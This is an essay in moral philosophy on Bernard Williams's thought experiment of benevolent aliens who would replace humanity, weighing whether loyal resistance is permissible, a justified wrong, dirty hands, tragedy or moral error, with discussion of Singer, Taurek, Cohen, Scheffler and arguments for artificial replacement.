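# Resisting Benevolent Replacers out of Loyalty to Humanity: Justified Wrong, Dirty Hands, Tragedy or Moral Error

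## The thought experiment and the possible verdicts

Most people give humans a special place in their moral thinking simply because they are human. Some philosophers call this a prejudice. The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended it in his essay *The Human Prejudice*, which ends with a thought experiment about aliens. Benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens come to think that things will never be better in this part of the universe until humanity is gone. Williams wrote that the only question left to ask then seems to be "Which side are you on?"

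Suppose the aliens are replacers, meaning they intend to take humanity's place. Suppose also that they are right that the outcome would be impartially better, meaning better when everyone's interests count equally. Some people fight them anyway, out of loyalty to humanity. Williams did not say whether these people are acting within their rights, doing something wrong for a good enough reason, or making a plain moral mistake.

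### Williams's aliens, from the hostile to the benevolent

Williams was writing against philosophers who regard the preference for humans as "speciesism", a bias on a level with racism and sexism. His chief opponent was Peter Singer, a utilitarian, which is to say someone who judges acts by their consequences for everyone they affect. Williams replied that people who favour human beings need not believe that humans matter more to the universe. He thought that nothing matters to the universe. Human beings matter more to human beings, and the preference need express nothing grander than that. In a description of the lecture version, which appears in the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, he traced his opponents' view to an attempt to project human attitudes onto the universe. (The essay also attacks their model of an ideal observer who takes in all suffering equally.)

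No other animal on Earth can ask for a justification or follow one. So Williams thought the only moral question about animals is how humans should treat them. He brings in aliens because visitors who could argue back would change this.

Williams starts with aliens who might want to eat people. The American philosopher Robert Nozick had argued that anyone who claims a right to eat less intelligent animals must grant the same right to visitors who surpass humans by the same margin. Williams doubts the argument, but his main point is that if such visitors proposed to eat us, "it would be quite crazy to debate their rights at all". He quotes the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner, who held that an attacking tiger is in the right and so is the man who strikes it down, since he is defending himself and not his right. Films such as *Independence Day* present a similarly simple case, in which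 aliens come to destroy and people fight back. Aliens who have come only to help, in ways that humans can recognise as help, are also an easy case.

Williams then imagines visitors who are kind but disgusting. Their faces seethe with what look like worms, and they want to live closely with human beings. Williams is not persuaded by the argument, which some philosophers would make, that the visitors' benevolence should settle the matter because it is a moral quality and disgustingness is not. He imagines that the visitors might aim, unaggressively, to make the whole world more disgusting. People would then stand to lose a world they could bear to live in, even though the visitors' good will was real.

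The next aliens are moderately good-looking, reasonable and extremely benevolent. They have run peaceable societies far more successfully than humans have, and have learned that too much cultural autonomy or "species-self-assertion" makes societies unstable. So they will painlessly rid people of their prejudices and, as far as necessary, of some of their cultural peculiarities. Williams asks whether the opponents of speciesism would want humans to join these aliens on principle, and not merely because resistance is hopeless.

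Williams expects humanity to split at this point into collaborators, who side with the aliens on principle, and resisters, who organise under banners such as "Defend humanity". He compares their quarrel to the one inside a small nation, such as the Basques, when a larger group wants to absorb it. The main lesson he draws from the fantasy is that the resisters, like the Basque separatists, are making an ethical appeal to the concept of loyalty to, or identity with, one's species. He adds that people already have this concept. When they are told only that there are human beings in a burning building, they send every rescuer they can, without first asking how intelligent or self-aware the victims are. Nobody has had to spell the concept out, because no other creature on Earth could appeal to the same consideration on behalf of a different species.

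The last case develops from the case of the managers. To have a principled case, collaborators need arguments that the aliens could share, so they appeal to moral principles that would hold for any rational being. Williams allows that such principles may exist. They might give the two species no guidance on how to live together, and then the best course could be a non-aggression pact and a safe distance. But if the two species do have to live together, and the aliens know from long experience that tolerating human prejudices breeds injustice, universal principles may not require even toleration of those prejudices. On those assumptions, Williams says, the collaborators must be right.

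He then asks whether something stronger follows. Fighting off hostile invaders seemed easy to justify because people defend themselves, but perhaps self-defense too is only a visceral human reaction. The aliens may come to see that human prejudices cannot be reformed and that the remedy is to remove the humans. A universal moralist who has agreed to everything so far but balks at this could not be sure that the reluctance was more than another self-serving prejudice.

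### What Williams leaves open

Williams says only that the collaborators *might* agree with informed and benevolent aliens who reached this conclusion, and that the project of rising above every human way of seeing things could end there. He does not claim that such aliens would necessarily reach it, or that the collaborators would then have to agree. He is warning one party in the dispute, not arguing that the other would be justified.

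Williams's positive claim is also modest. He argues that loyalty to one's species is a coherent ethical idea that people already use, which does not establish that the loyalty is good, let alone that it outweighs a better future for everyone else. He says that people may argue over the merits of any such concept. He grants that appeals to group identity often come with coercive rhetoric, lies and violence, and that some of these objections carry over to the ways in which people express their identity as a species. He shows his own sympathies in the last sentence, where he says that he finds many things to loathe about human beings but that their sense of ethical identity as a species is not one of them. Expressing that sympathy does not amount to defending any particular act.

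Williams's critics have answered his closing question more often than the underlying one, which is whether believers in universal principles could justify resistance *morally* without relying on a special concern for humans. Singer would side with whoever is right, even against humanity. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu replied that people could have most reason to desert their moral duty and resist out of self-interest. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, objects that this changes the subject. The objection seems correct, since it was never in doubt that fighting for one's life would be prudent.

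Someone can sincerely answer "Which side are you on?" and still have chosen wrongly, or have chosen permissibly but wronged others in the process. Williams might have refused to judge the resisters' choice, since he warned against trying to justify humanity "before a higher court", and asking for a verdict on them can sound like an appeal to that court. But people judge one another's loyalties all the time without one. A resistance movement would have to decide whether its members may lie to the aliens, wreck their ships or kill them, and the members would argue about this in the moral terms they already use about families, nations and wars.

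### Reasons, permissions and excuses

The inquiry depends on several distinctions, including one between impartial reasons, which count everyone's interests equally, and partial reasons, which come from a person's own commitments and ties. Lange (2022), in *The ethics of partiality*, gives the example of someone who spends an afternoon playing the drums. The drummer could be doing something better from an impartial point of view, but has a reason to play that other people lack, because the hobby is the drummer's own. By stipulation, impartial reasons favor the benevolent aliens, so any defense of the resisters must rest on something else, most obviously loyalty.

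Partial reasons can *permit* someone to bring about less good than possible, or they can *require* it. I may spend my evening with a friend even when a stranger would have gained more from my help, but I may also help the stranger. Such permissions are agent-relative, meaning that they belong to the person with the tie and do not automatically pass to a bystander. A parent whose child is drowning in a river has no such choice. In Lange's example, the parent may have to risk death for the child, though not for a stranger. Duties that arise from a special relationship are called associative duties. Lange's survey lists relationships that might ground them, from parents and friends to "members of the same species". The survey's mention of species membership does not show that it grounds such duties, but if it does, humans might be obliged to resist replacement, not merely permitted to.

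The third distinction, between justifications and excuses, was made central to modern philosophy by Austin (1961) in *A Plea for Excuses*. Someone who justifies an act denies that it was wrong, while someone who excuses it denies that the agent was responsible for it. Bruno (2022), in *Being Fully Excused for Wrongdoing*, describes a grocer called Dudley. Mobsters threaten to beat Dudley up unless he fires a good employee and hires one of their relatives, and he gives in. On the standard view, Dudley has acted wrongly, since the employee did not deserve to be fired, but the threat excuses him and it would be unfitting to blame him. If the threat had been terrible enough, firing the employee might have been right, in which case Dudley would have a justification and need no excuse.

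### The verdicts to be tested

A resister's conduct could receive any of five verdicts. The verdicts apply to individual acts, not whole lives, so the same person might receive one for hiding in the hills and another for blowing up a crowded ship.

The most favourable verdict is that resistance is permissible and wrongs no one. This requires that loyalty or self-defence permit a person to obstruct a better outcome, and that whoever suffers from the resistance have no right against it. Someone who merely refuses to cooperate seems to meet the second condition easily, unless the aliens or the future inhabitants of their better world have a claim on humanity to make way. Killing the aliens would meet it only if they had lost their right not to be killed through something they had done, and it is far from obvious that kindly beings acting for the best have lost it.

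If they still have that right, the resister may be doing a justified wrong, meaning an act that is right all things considered but still wrongs someone. The stock example comes from Feinberg's *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (1977). A backpacker caught in a blizzard smashes the window of a locked cabin, eats the absent owner's food and burns the furniture to keep warm. The backpacker is surely justified, but the cabin and its contents belong to someone else. Feinberg borrows a distinction from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who holds that to *violate* a right is to *infringe* it wrongly. On this distinction, the backpacker infringes the owner's right but does not violate it.

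The usual evidence that a justified act still wronged someone is that the person who did it owes the victim something afterwards. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Compensation & Proportionality in War*, imagines a dozen people trapped in the path of a runaway trolley, who save themselves by throwing a rock at a switch. The trolley turns onto another track and severs an innocent woman's arm. He says they were justified, but she can still demand compensation from them. Christie (2006), in *The Unwarranted Conclusions Drawn From Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co*, however, denies that a person who destroys property to save a human life has to pay for it, which would make the cabin a much weaker example.

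These cases differ from the resister's in a more awkward way. The people at the switch accept a smaller harm to prevent a larger one, and Bazargan-Forward defines infringement in those terms, as acting against a right when the consequences justify doing so overall. Loyal resisters instead harm others to prevent the better outcome. If their resistance is a justified wrong, the justification must come from something other than the balance of good and bad results.

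Dirty hands is a graver condition. Eggert (2023), in *Dirty Hands Defended*, takes the idea from the political philosopher Michael Walzer. An agent has dirty hands when necessity requires an act that is still a wrong, and remorse for it is fitting. One of Eggert's examples is the deputy police chief of Frankfurt, who in 2002 ordered his officers to threaten a kidnapper with torture because he feared for the life of an eleven-year-old boy. By contrast, nobody expects the backpacker to remain troubled by the broken window. Resisters would have dirty hands only if fighting was the right thing to do, the wrong to the aliens was serious, and guilt was a fitting response to it. The sceptics Eggert answers would also have to be mistaken in holding that an act that is right all things considered cannot, in any meaningful sense, still be wrong.

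In a tragedy there is no right thing to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, a person faces a genuine dilemma when they are under two moral requirements, can meet either but not both, and neither overrides the other. Returning a borrowed weapon to a friend who has gone out of his mind does not qualify, because preventing harm plainly comes first. The standard candidate is from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a guard at a Nazi camp makes a mother choose which of her two children will die, and tells her that both will die if she refuses. By this test, a mere permission to resist could never produce a tragedy, since a person could stand aside and do no wrong. Loyalty would have to *require* resistance, something else would have to forbid it, and neither requirement could override the other. Regret or a debt afterwards would not be enough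 to prove that the case was a tragedy. As *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) points out, breaking an obligation can leave a person owing an apology or compensation even where breaking it was not wrong.

The remaining verdict is that resistance is a moral error. This would be true if loyalty to humanity gave the resisters no reason, or too weak a reason, to oppose the better outcome, and if self-defence did not justify resistance either. Even then, the resisters might not be to blame. They might plead duress, as Dudley could, since few threats are worse than the end of one's kind. Bruno notes that duress excuses an act only if the threat falls within a "sweet spot", serious enough to remove the blame but not so serious that it justifies the act, and doubts that there is one. The resisters might also plead ignorance, if they had good grounds to distrust the aliens' forecast. But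 some philosophers hold that what a person ought to do depends on that person's evidence, and on their view resisters who reasonably disbelieved the aliens may have made no moral error.

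## Settling what "a better outcome" grants

In *The Human Prejudice*, Williams never explains how his aliens would remove humanity or who would then be better off. The answers to both questions affect what the resisters are resisting.

The replacers could remove humanity in at least three ways. In the killing case, they painlessly kill every living human. In the sterilising case, they let everyone live out a natural life but prevent anyone from having children. In the crowding-out case, they leave humans alone but take over the land, energy and materials that later generations would have needed, so humanity dwindles. Someone alive today would lose the rest of their life in the killing case and the chance to have children in the sterilising case. In the crowding-out case, they might lose only the hope that people like them will carry on.

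The gain can also differ in its source. It might come from preventing harm. Williams's aliens blame human prejudices for injustice, so removing humans would presumably prevent some of it. Singer read the case this way. Grau quotes him imagining a judge who sees no alternative to removal if "much greater injustice and misery" are to be avoided. The gain might instead come from creating better lives. Savulescu, whom Grau also quotes, thinks people might have reason to save or create "vastly superior lives" rather than continue the human line. On that version, even if humans hurt no one, they take up room that others would use better.

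The difference is clear if the resisters win. If the replacers were averting harm, somebody now suffers that harm. If they were creating better lives, the beings who would have lived those lives never exist, and it is hard to identify anyone the resisters have made worse off.

### Some invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented, and the unit is a billion good human lives. Suppose ten billion people are alive and have, on average, half a life ahead of them, which makes 5 units. Suppose another 95 billion would be born if humanity continued, which makes 95 more. Removing humanity therefore means losing up to 100 units.

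Suppose the gain to be weighed against this is 300. In the harm version, 300 is the harm that humans would otherwise do to beings who will exist whatever happens to humanity. In the better-lives version, humans harm nobody, and 300 is the worth of 100 billion replacers' lives, each three times as good as a human life. Suppose too that each sterilised person loses the equivalent of a tenth of a life by missing out on parenthood, and that in the crowding-out case 15 billion descendants are born before the resources run out.

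| Case | Loss to living humans | Loss of future human lives | Gain | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 5 | 95 | 300 | 200 |
| Sterilising | 1 | 95 | 300 | 204 |
| Crowding-out | 0 | 80 | 300 | 220 |

The net gain barely changes from one row to the next. Killing ten billion people comes out only slightly worse than leaving them in peace, because the future is so much larger than the present. We can therefore infer almost nothing about what the replacers did to anybody from a gain of about 200 units. Anyone who thinks killing people is enormously worse than outcompeting their descendants must be relying on something the totals don't include.

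The totals also count the 95 billion unborn humans as a loss. Some philosophers would leave them out, on the ground that never being born harms nobody. But then they should also leave out the 300 in the better-lives version, since those lives too would merely fail to begin, and the killing case would show a net loss of 5. The gain in the harm version would remain, because the beings who benefit exist anyway. Anyone who grants that replacement is better *because it creates better lives* therefore accepts a contested view about the value of creating people, which the harm version doesn't require.

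The aliens are right by stipulation, so it is a mistake, though a common one, to defend the resisters by arguing that the aliens may have overlooked some way of reforming people or flattered themselves about their own societies. In real life such doubts would be excellent grounds for refusing to step aside, and Singer himself calls it "fantastic" to imagine that a fair-minded and well-informed judge could ever reach the aliens' conclusion. But a defence that depends on the aliens being wrong defends only people who are fighting a mistake, and hardly anyone finds those people difficult to defend.

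### Better from whose point of view?

Williams would object to the stipulation itself. He thinks people are confused when they feel dwarfed by the size of the universe and conclude that human activities are absurd. They believe that human life fails a test of cosmic significance, but in his view there is no such test. The same reasoning rules out saying that the universe would be better off with the replacers in it. Williams argues that it makes no sense to call human culture simply better than the "truly wonderful" variety of insects. If he is right, it also makes no sense to call alien culture simply better than ours.

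However, a judgment can be impartial without being made from the universe's point of view. Williams himself allows for a point of view between the universe's and our own, that of other creatures whose opinion of human activities people could respect. An outcome could be impartially better in the sense that impartial humans and impartial aliens would both rank it higher.

Philosophers often model this kind of judgment with an ideal observer, whom Roderick Firth described as "omniscient, disinterested, dispassionate, but otherwise normal". Williams works with a simple version, an observer who takes on all the suffering in the world equally and wants there to be as little as possible. He says that feeling every creature's pain as vividly as one's own, even for a few seconds, would be "an unendurable nightmare", and that anyone who really acted on it would annihilate the planet, along with any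 other planet that contained as much suffering.

Singer and Savulescu both reply that this argument works only against negative utilitarianism, the view that people should minimise suffering and need not promote happiness. An observer who also took in the world's pleasures would destroy the planet only if the suffering outweighed them, and Singer says only an extreme pessimist would expect that.

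Grau thinks they have missed the point. Williams surely knew that Singer counts happiness, and he chose the simplest version because he thought the trouble affected every version. An observer anything like a human being would be in such torment that access to the world's pleasures would be little consolation. Grau compares this to the scene in *The Brothers Karamazov* where Ivan asks Alyosha whether he would build a world of lasting happiness on the torture of one small child, and Alyosha says he would not. Grau admits that refusing to create a world is different from destroying one that already exists.

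Grau is probably right that nobody could feel all this and stay sane, but it is less clear why a judge would have to feel it. A health minister who moves money from one disease to another compares the suffering on each side without undergoing any of it. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2026) describes a more suitable judge, a visitor from space who has human science and the range of human ethical views. The visitor must balance the interests of every creature on Earth that may be sentient, which requires weighing those interests but not feeling them. According to the paper, it is by no means clear that such a visitor would give humans their usual priority.

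Grau's tormented observer, whom no amount of happiness could console, would want the aliens' worlds gone too, unless the aliens never suffer. For this observer, the better-lives version contains no gain, and only the harm version remains.

The philosopher Philippa Foot raised a more basic objection in a 1985 paper. According to a University of Oxford obituary, she challenged consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, to explain what it means for a state of affairs to be "good, period". She told Voorhoeve (2009), in *The Grammar of Goodness*, that she could not get her "feet on the ground" with an idea like the best state of affairs, whereas virtues and vices made sense to her. She proposed returning "good state of affairs" to its everyday use, in which it refers to the kinds of things a benevolent person should want.

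This reading suits the thought experiment because the aliens are benevolent by hypothesis. Granting that their outcome is better means granting that a benevolent person should want it. But benevolence is only one of several virtues. A just judge will not convict an innocent man to stop a riot, even though a benevolent person should want the riot to stop. We can therefore still stipulate that the aliens' outcome is better despite Foot's objection, but only in this weaker sense, which no longer settles what to do.

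### Taurek's coin

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, the philosopher John Taurek (1977) went further and denied that such outcomes are better or worse in themselves. He imagines having a supply of a drug that six people will die without. One of them, David, needs all of it, while each of the other five needs only a fifth. Most people think Taurek should save the five unless he has some special reason not to. If all six were strangers to him, Taurek would toss a coin, even if the choice were between David and fifty others.

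Taurek asks the reader to suppose that David owns the drug and that someone tries to persuade him to give it up because five deaths would be worse than one. David might well ask, "Worse for whom?" His own death is worse for him, and theirs are worse for them. Taurek thinks nothing more can be said about which is worse. If five people die, nobody suffers a loss five times as great as David's, just as many people's mild headaches do not give anyone a migraine. Taurek would save five valuable objects from a fire before he saved one, because he cares about objects for their value, but he cares about a person's death because of what that person loses.

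The resisters could borrow David's question, but they would have to accept what follows from it. If an outcome can be worse only *for* someone, it makes no sense to stipulate that replacement has a better outcome overall, and loyalty has nothing to conflict with. The resisters would also have to stop saying that the deaths of ten billion humans would be a worse thing than the death of one alien, which a movement to defend humanity would presumably want to keep saying.

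Few philosophers have followed Taurek this far. *Don't Count on Taurek* (2014) notes that even many non-consequentialists think his scepticism about numbers goes too far. Frances Kamm, herself a critic of consequentialism, offers a way to recover the impersonal judgment, which Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) explains. She imagines that whenever Jim gets a headache, Joe's goes away. The change is bad for Jim and good for Joe, yet an onlooker can see that things are no worse overall. Little more is needed to conclude that things would be worse if a third person got a headache along with Jim.

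In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) attacks a different part of the argument. Suppose a bystander can save either the life of one stranger, X, or the arm of another, Y. Taurek holds that Y would be permitted to save his own arm, and that what the bystander ought to do must be the same as what Y ought to do. He concludes that the bystander has no duty to save X's life. Parfit asks whether some difference between Y and the bystander might give the bystander a duty that Y lacks. An obvious candidate is that the arm is Y's, and only Y would have to live without it.

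If that difference counts, David may keep his drug even though it would be better if the five lived. This would help the resisters much more than Taurek's own view does. They could admit that the replacers' outcome is better and still deny that they have to make way for it. They would then need to show that humanity's relation to its own future is somewhat like Y's relation to his arm.

### Arguments that replacement would be better

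Some philosophers have argued for something close to the stipulation. In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), Shiller argues that once people can design artificial creatures that live much better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently, humanity should engineer its own extinction to make room for them. He assumes that artificial minds could match natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, and that it would be comparatively easy to build them without human cruelty, unfulfillable desires or bodily decay.

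The moral premise is "future beneficence", which holds that people should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when they can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who will exist. Shiller supports it with a principle that is harder to reject. Most people think it wrong to enrich themselves now by wrecking the climate for their descendants. Yet under a different policy, different people would be born, so those who inherit the wrecked climate cannot complain that it left them worse off. The wrong must therefore be choosing a lower level of well-being over a higher one. If it is wrong to choose the lower level by doing damage, Shiller sees no good reason why it should be fine to choose it by passing up an improvement.

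A critic might answer that people have strong reasons not to make the future worse but only weak reasons to make it better. Shiller replies that most large policies do both. If benefits could not offset harms, people might be barred from policies that were good on the whole but included some serious harm. This reply shows that benefits must count for something, but not that they count as much as harms, which a believer in a *moderate* asymmetry would dispute.

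The rest of the argument is that the land, energy and materials that support a human life could support a better life of another kind, so continuing the human line means forgoing better lives. Shiller considers the objection that human imperfections give life its depth, and answers that designers could include whatever imperfections are worth having, since evolution is unlikely to have produced the ideal amount of misery. To the objection that humans add to the world's diversity, Shiller answers that artificial creatures could be far more varied, and that a few small human communities would in any case be enough. This last concession makes the thesis somewhat less drastic, because if a token population may remain, the argument supports a much smaller humanity and does not require extinction.

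Shiller's argument belongs to the better-lives version, but it has conditions that Williams's aliens ignore. It rules out suicide and the use of force against the wishes of existing people. Humanity would disappear by having artificial successors instead of children, or by having fewer children in each generation, and the last humans would live in comfort. The killing case plainly fails the test that existing people lose little, since it takes 5 units from them. The sterilising and crowding-out cases come closer to passing, but an outsider who imposed either would be doing what Shiller says the argument does not justify. Shiller also leaves open whether stepping aside is a duty, and claims only that it would be the "good and decent" thing to do.

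Shiller accepts that readers may treat the whole argument as a reductio, a proof that one of its assumptions is false because its conclusion is unacceptable. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong take up the same choice more generally, in a review for the journal *Ethics* of three books on the moral claims of animals and AI. They show how quickly humanity loses its priority under ordinary principles. Suppose we owe creatures concern in proportion to their capacity for pleasure and pain, and many insects have at least a millionth of a human's capacity. There are about 10^19 insects, so together they would count for as much as ten trillion humans, more than a thousand times the number alive.

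Giving up utilitarianism does not obviously help. If humans outrank other animals because of their rationality, social life and emotional depth, beings with more of these qualities should outrank humans. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong call it "suspiciously convenient" to suppose that only humans have passed the one threshold that matters most. They raise the possibility that humanity has a duty to create its superiors and can then bow out.

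They agree that such principles lead to such conclusions, but are "of two minds" about how to respond. One is tempted to conclude that humanity does not deserve its usual priority. The other would rather replace or qualify any principle that implies this. The first response has some support because moral intuitions formed in a world with only one talking species might be as unreliable here as everyday physical intuitions are near a black hole. The second has some support because people cannot test a moral principle without appealing to some intuition.

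A third option requires giving up less than either of the other two. The conclusion that repels people is usually that humans must *give way*. Reaching it takes both a ranking of outcomes and a rule to bring about the best one, so someone who finds it absurd can keep the ranking and drop the rule.

### Better, right and entitled

Some good reasons to drop it have nothing to do with aliens. Williams asks how the ideal observer's ranking, even if reliable, would connect with what each of us should be trying to do. His example is the suffering that wild animals inflict on one another. This must make up a large part of what the observer sees, yet the idea that people should police nature strikes Williams as crazy, and he finds the usual utilitarian excuse, that it would be an inefficient use of time, "pallid and unconvincing". Foot argues in *Utilitarianism and the Virtues* that it is sometimes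 morally permissible to do less than what is best overall. Most people would add that it is sometimes wrong to do what is best. For example, a surgeon who kills one healthy patient to give five others the organs they need commits murder, even though the outcome is better.

So the 200 units in the killing case do not make the killing right. The replacers would still need a lesser-evil justification, which permits harming innocent people to prevent substantially greater harm to others. In the better-lives version, there is no greater harm to prevent.

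Taurek raises a difficulty for relying on this gap between the better and the right. He thinks that anyone who calls one outcome better in itself admits that they ought to prefer it, and that failing to prefer it is a moral shortcoming. If he is right, resisters who accept the stipulation must concede that they ought to hope they lose. But it seems possible to judge an outcome better without being obliged to prefer it. A mother whose daughter has the last place in a drug trial may know that another child would benefit more from it. She can agree that it would be better, counting both children equally, if the other child had the place, and still hope that her daughter keeps it. Few people would think this a moral shortcoming.

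Being benevolent also does not entitle the replacers to what others have, because benevolence is only about what they want for others. Taurek says that if the five strangers attacked David and took his drug, they would be murderers, and that David and his friends could fight them off. If a kind stranger who didn't need the drug took it for the five instead, the thief's motives would be better, but the drug would still belong to David.

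A philosopher could close the gap by adding a premise. Savulescu comes close when he says, in a passage Grau quotes, that on his kind of view "smarter people DO have more of a right to live". If that were true, superior aliens might have a stronger claim than humans to the planet's resources, or even to survival. But this is a claim about rights, and it needs its own argument. Someone can agree that the aliens' future would contain more good than ours without accepting that claim.

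## Whether loyalty to humanity is a reason against the better outcome

Even if a better outcome doesn't settle what people ought to do, the resisters need a reason to oppose it. They appeal to loyalty to humanity, but Singer thinks this loyalty should count for nothing.

In a passage that Grau quotes, Singer compares standing by one's species to standing by one's country, race or religion, and calls all of these tribal instincts. He says the right and courageous reply to Williams is "I'm on the side that does what is right". William Godwin, a forerunner of the utilitarians, made the same complaint earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Loyalty* quotes him asking what magic there is in the pronoun "my" that would entitle anyone to overrule impartial truth.

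But the resisters could also say that they are on the side that does what is right. Singer's reply excludes them only if loyalty can never help to make an act right, which is the point in dispute. The reply works well against people who would back their tribe whatever it did, but few defenders of loyalty want to defend them. Loyalty can have limits, as when a mother refuses to help her son hide a body but still visits him in prison.

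Savulescu thinks the resisters are permitted to fight, but only out of self-interest. He compares an alien or enhanced human who tries to kill an ordinary human for the sake of a better world to someone who tries to kill a deaf person for the same reason.

Grau complains that the appeal to self-interest changes the subject. It also leaves out the resisters who most need a justification, those who aren't acting from self-interest. A seventy-year-old who never wanted children loses almost nothing in the sterilising or crowding-out case, yet might well join the resistance. A young resister who volunteers for a mission with no way back isn't acting from self-interest at all. Ewin observes in *Loyalties, and Why Loyalty Should be Ignored* that loyalty makes people identify with others and so takes them beyond the limited self of selfishness.

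Savulescu's stronger argument is that species membership is arbitrary. It consists in being able to interbreed or having certain chromosomes, and he thinks such facts have no moral significance in themselves. He imagines people discovering that half the population is made of silicon rather than carbon. They probably wouldn't be much bothered, so he infers that species can't be what matters to them.

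Grau answers with a point from the philosophers Cora Diamond and Raimond Gaita. The concept of a human being that people use in moral life is older than genetics and doesn't depend on it, so people would still regard their silicon neighbours as human. This seems right, but it creates a problem for the resisters. If the neighbours count as human because they have grown up, worked and married among everyone else, replacers who lived among humans for long enough might come to count as well. The resisters' objection would then be strongest when the aliens arrived and would weaken the longer they stayed.

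### Reasons that start from existing commitments

Williams's general theory of reasons explains why he did not ask the resisters to prove humanity's worth. On this theory, a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from what already motivates them. These motivations, which he collectively called "S", include desires but also "patterns of emotional reaction, personal loyalties, and various projects". Someone loyal to humanity can therefore have a reason to resist without first showing that humanity deserves that loyalty.

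Savulescu objects that this makes reasons depend on whatever people happen to care about, so parents who didn't care about their children would have no reason to care. Grau replies that deliberation, as Williams understood it, includes imagination and can change what a person wants, so indifferent parents may have a reason to care if reflection could bring them to it. He adds that Savulescu's own view doesn't favour the aliens. If some reasons hold regardless of what anyone cares about, they could include a reason for humans to care about humanity, and Savulescu never shows that they include the reasons to value rationality or self-awareness.

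The main weakness of Williams's theory here is that it takes so little to have a reason. A racist who is devoted to white people has a reason by the same test, so having a reason can't be what justifies resistance. The theory also implies that a person who has thought hard about it and finds no loyalty to the species has no reason of this kind to resist. Any *duty* to do so would have to come from somewhere else.

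The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler ties reasons more closely to relationships. In *Projects, Relationships, and Reasons*, he argues that valuing a relationship with someone for its own sake partly consists in treating that person's needs, interests and desires as reasons one would otherwise lack. A man who sees no reason to visit his friend in hospital doesn't value the friendship, even if he says he does. Abizadeh and Gilabert's *Is There a Genuine Tension Between Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism and Special Responsibilities?* (2008) summarises his position as the view that some relationships are valuable in themselves and give rise to "underived" responsibilities, which don't follow from a more general duty. Scheffler's earlier lecture, *Families, Nations and Strangers* (1994), described the ordinary view that people owe everyone a few things, such as not mistreating them, and often owe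 much more to members of their own groups and to those close to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later called the reasons from such ties "presumptively decisive".

It matters that these responsibilities are underived. Utilitarians usually defend loyalty by arguing that the world goes better with it. R. M. Hare argued that if mothers cared equally for every child in the world, the responsibility would be so diluted that children would be worse looked after. Peter Railton lets people act from love without calculating, as long as this in fact does the most good. Neither argument can justify the resisters, because by stipulation things go worse if they win. Railton's might explain why good people would resist anyway, but that sounds more like an excuse than a justification.

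Andrew Oldenquist went further than Scheffler, holding that "all morality is tribal morality". In his 1982 paper *Loyalties*, he argued that loyalties define communities within which people treat equals equally and protect the common good. *The Evolution of Morals* contains a similar argument under the name "group egoism". Moralists like to say that if I may do something, everyone may. The natural response is "Every what?", and the possible answers include fellow club members, fellow Americans, human beings, rational beings and beings that can suffer.

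As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Oldenquist does little to show that tribal morality has priority, except perhaps that it develops first. The longer list of tribes is also a problem for the resisters, because the replacers are rational beings and presumably can suffer. If all morality is tribal, the collaborators also have a tribe, which includes the aliens. A human who belongs to both tribes still needs to know which to stand by when they conflict, and the theory of tribal morality provides no way to decide.

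### Keeping what already exists

Resisters could appeal to a different kind of attachment, described by the Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen. In an essay published after his death, he defended a bias in favour of keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, explain its two forms. Particular valuing is directed at things that are valuable in themselves. Suppose builders could put up a finer Great Pyramid, but only by demolishing the present one to use its site. On Cohen's view, the old pyramid's existence may be reason enough to leave it alone, although the new one would be better. Personal valuing can be directed at things that are not valuable in themselves. A family may keep a barely serviceable dining table because a dead relative built it, or because of the conversations they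 have had around it.

Cohen thought people had two reasons to preserve human beings. One is that humans have a certain form of value, and the other is "that they are us". He would not even want geneticists to remove all human faults, such as envy, because he suspected that the faults are part of the package people cherish. He therefore seems to side with the resisters even against Williams's milder aliens, who would reform human beings rather than remove them.

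Pugh and colleagues recommend reading Cohen as saying how people should respond to the value a thing has, not that its existence adds a special further value. Resisters who follow him can then accept the whole impartial ranking and still have a reason to keep humanity. If they instead claimed that existing things are worth more because they exist, a critic might suspect double counting, since an impartial ranking should already include that extra worth, and the aliens' future ranks higher even so.

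Anyone can see that the pyramid is worth keeping, though, whereas only the family has a reason to keep the table. If humanity is valuable in the way the pyramid is, the replacers themselves have some reason to preserve it. Loyalty to humanity resembles the family's attitude to the table, and the replacers could understand that loyalty without sharing it.

Cohen admitted that a valuable enough new thing can outweigh the bias. It may then be right to go ahead, and fitting to lament what is lost. Pugh and colleagues also doubt that he has ruled out status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things because they are already in place. One test is to suppose that the replacers had settled this part of the universe first and humans had arrived with plans for something better. A consistent follower of Cohen would have to see a reason to spare the replacers' civilisation, just as there is now a reason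 to spare ours. A resister who saw no such reason would be showing a preference for humans rather than conservatism in Cohen's sense.

### A weak partiality for humanity

Although Savulescu attacked Williams's essay, he and his co-authors Pugh and Kahane allow some partiality towards humanity. They start from a familiar kind of partial reason. Suppose two strangers are drowning on one side of a pier and your brother is drowning on the other, and you can reach only one side. Normally you would have to save the two, but it seems permissible to save your brother.

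Pugh and colleagues change one detail of Williams's burning building case by supposing that the humans inside are permanently unconscious. It is much less plausible that people would then send every rescuer they could. They conclude that people in the original case were moved by the thought that *persons* were inside, meaning beings with capacities such as self-awareness and reason.

Savulescu makes a similar argument elsewhere, that people who disconnect the feeding tubes of severely brain-damaged patients show that they don't value human life as such. Grau doubts that disconnecting a tube shows this, and says that many everyday practices suggest people do value it. His most striking example, which he takes from Diamond, is that people don't eat their dead. They still treat a corpse as one of their own, although it has none of the capacities of a person.

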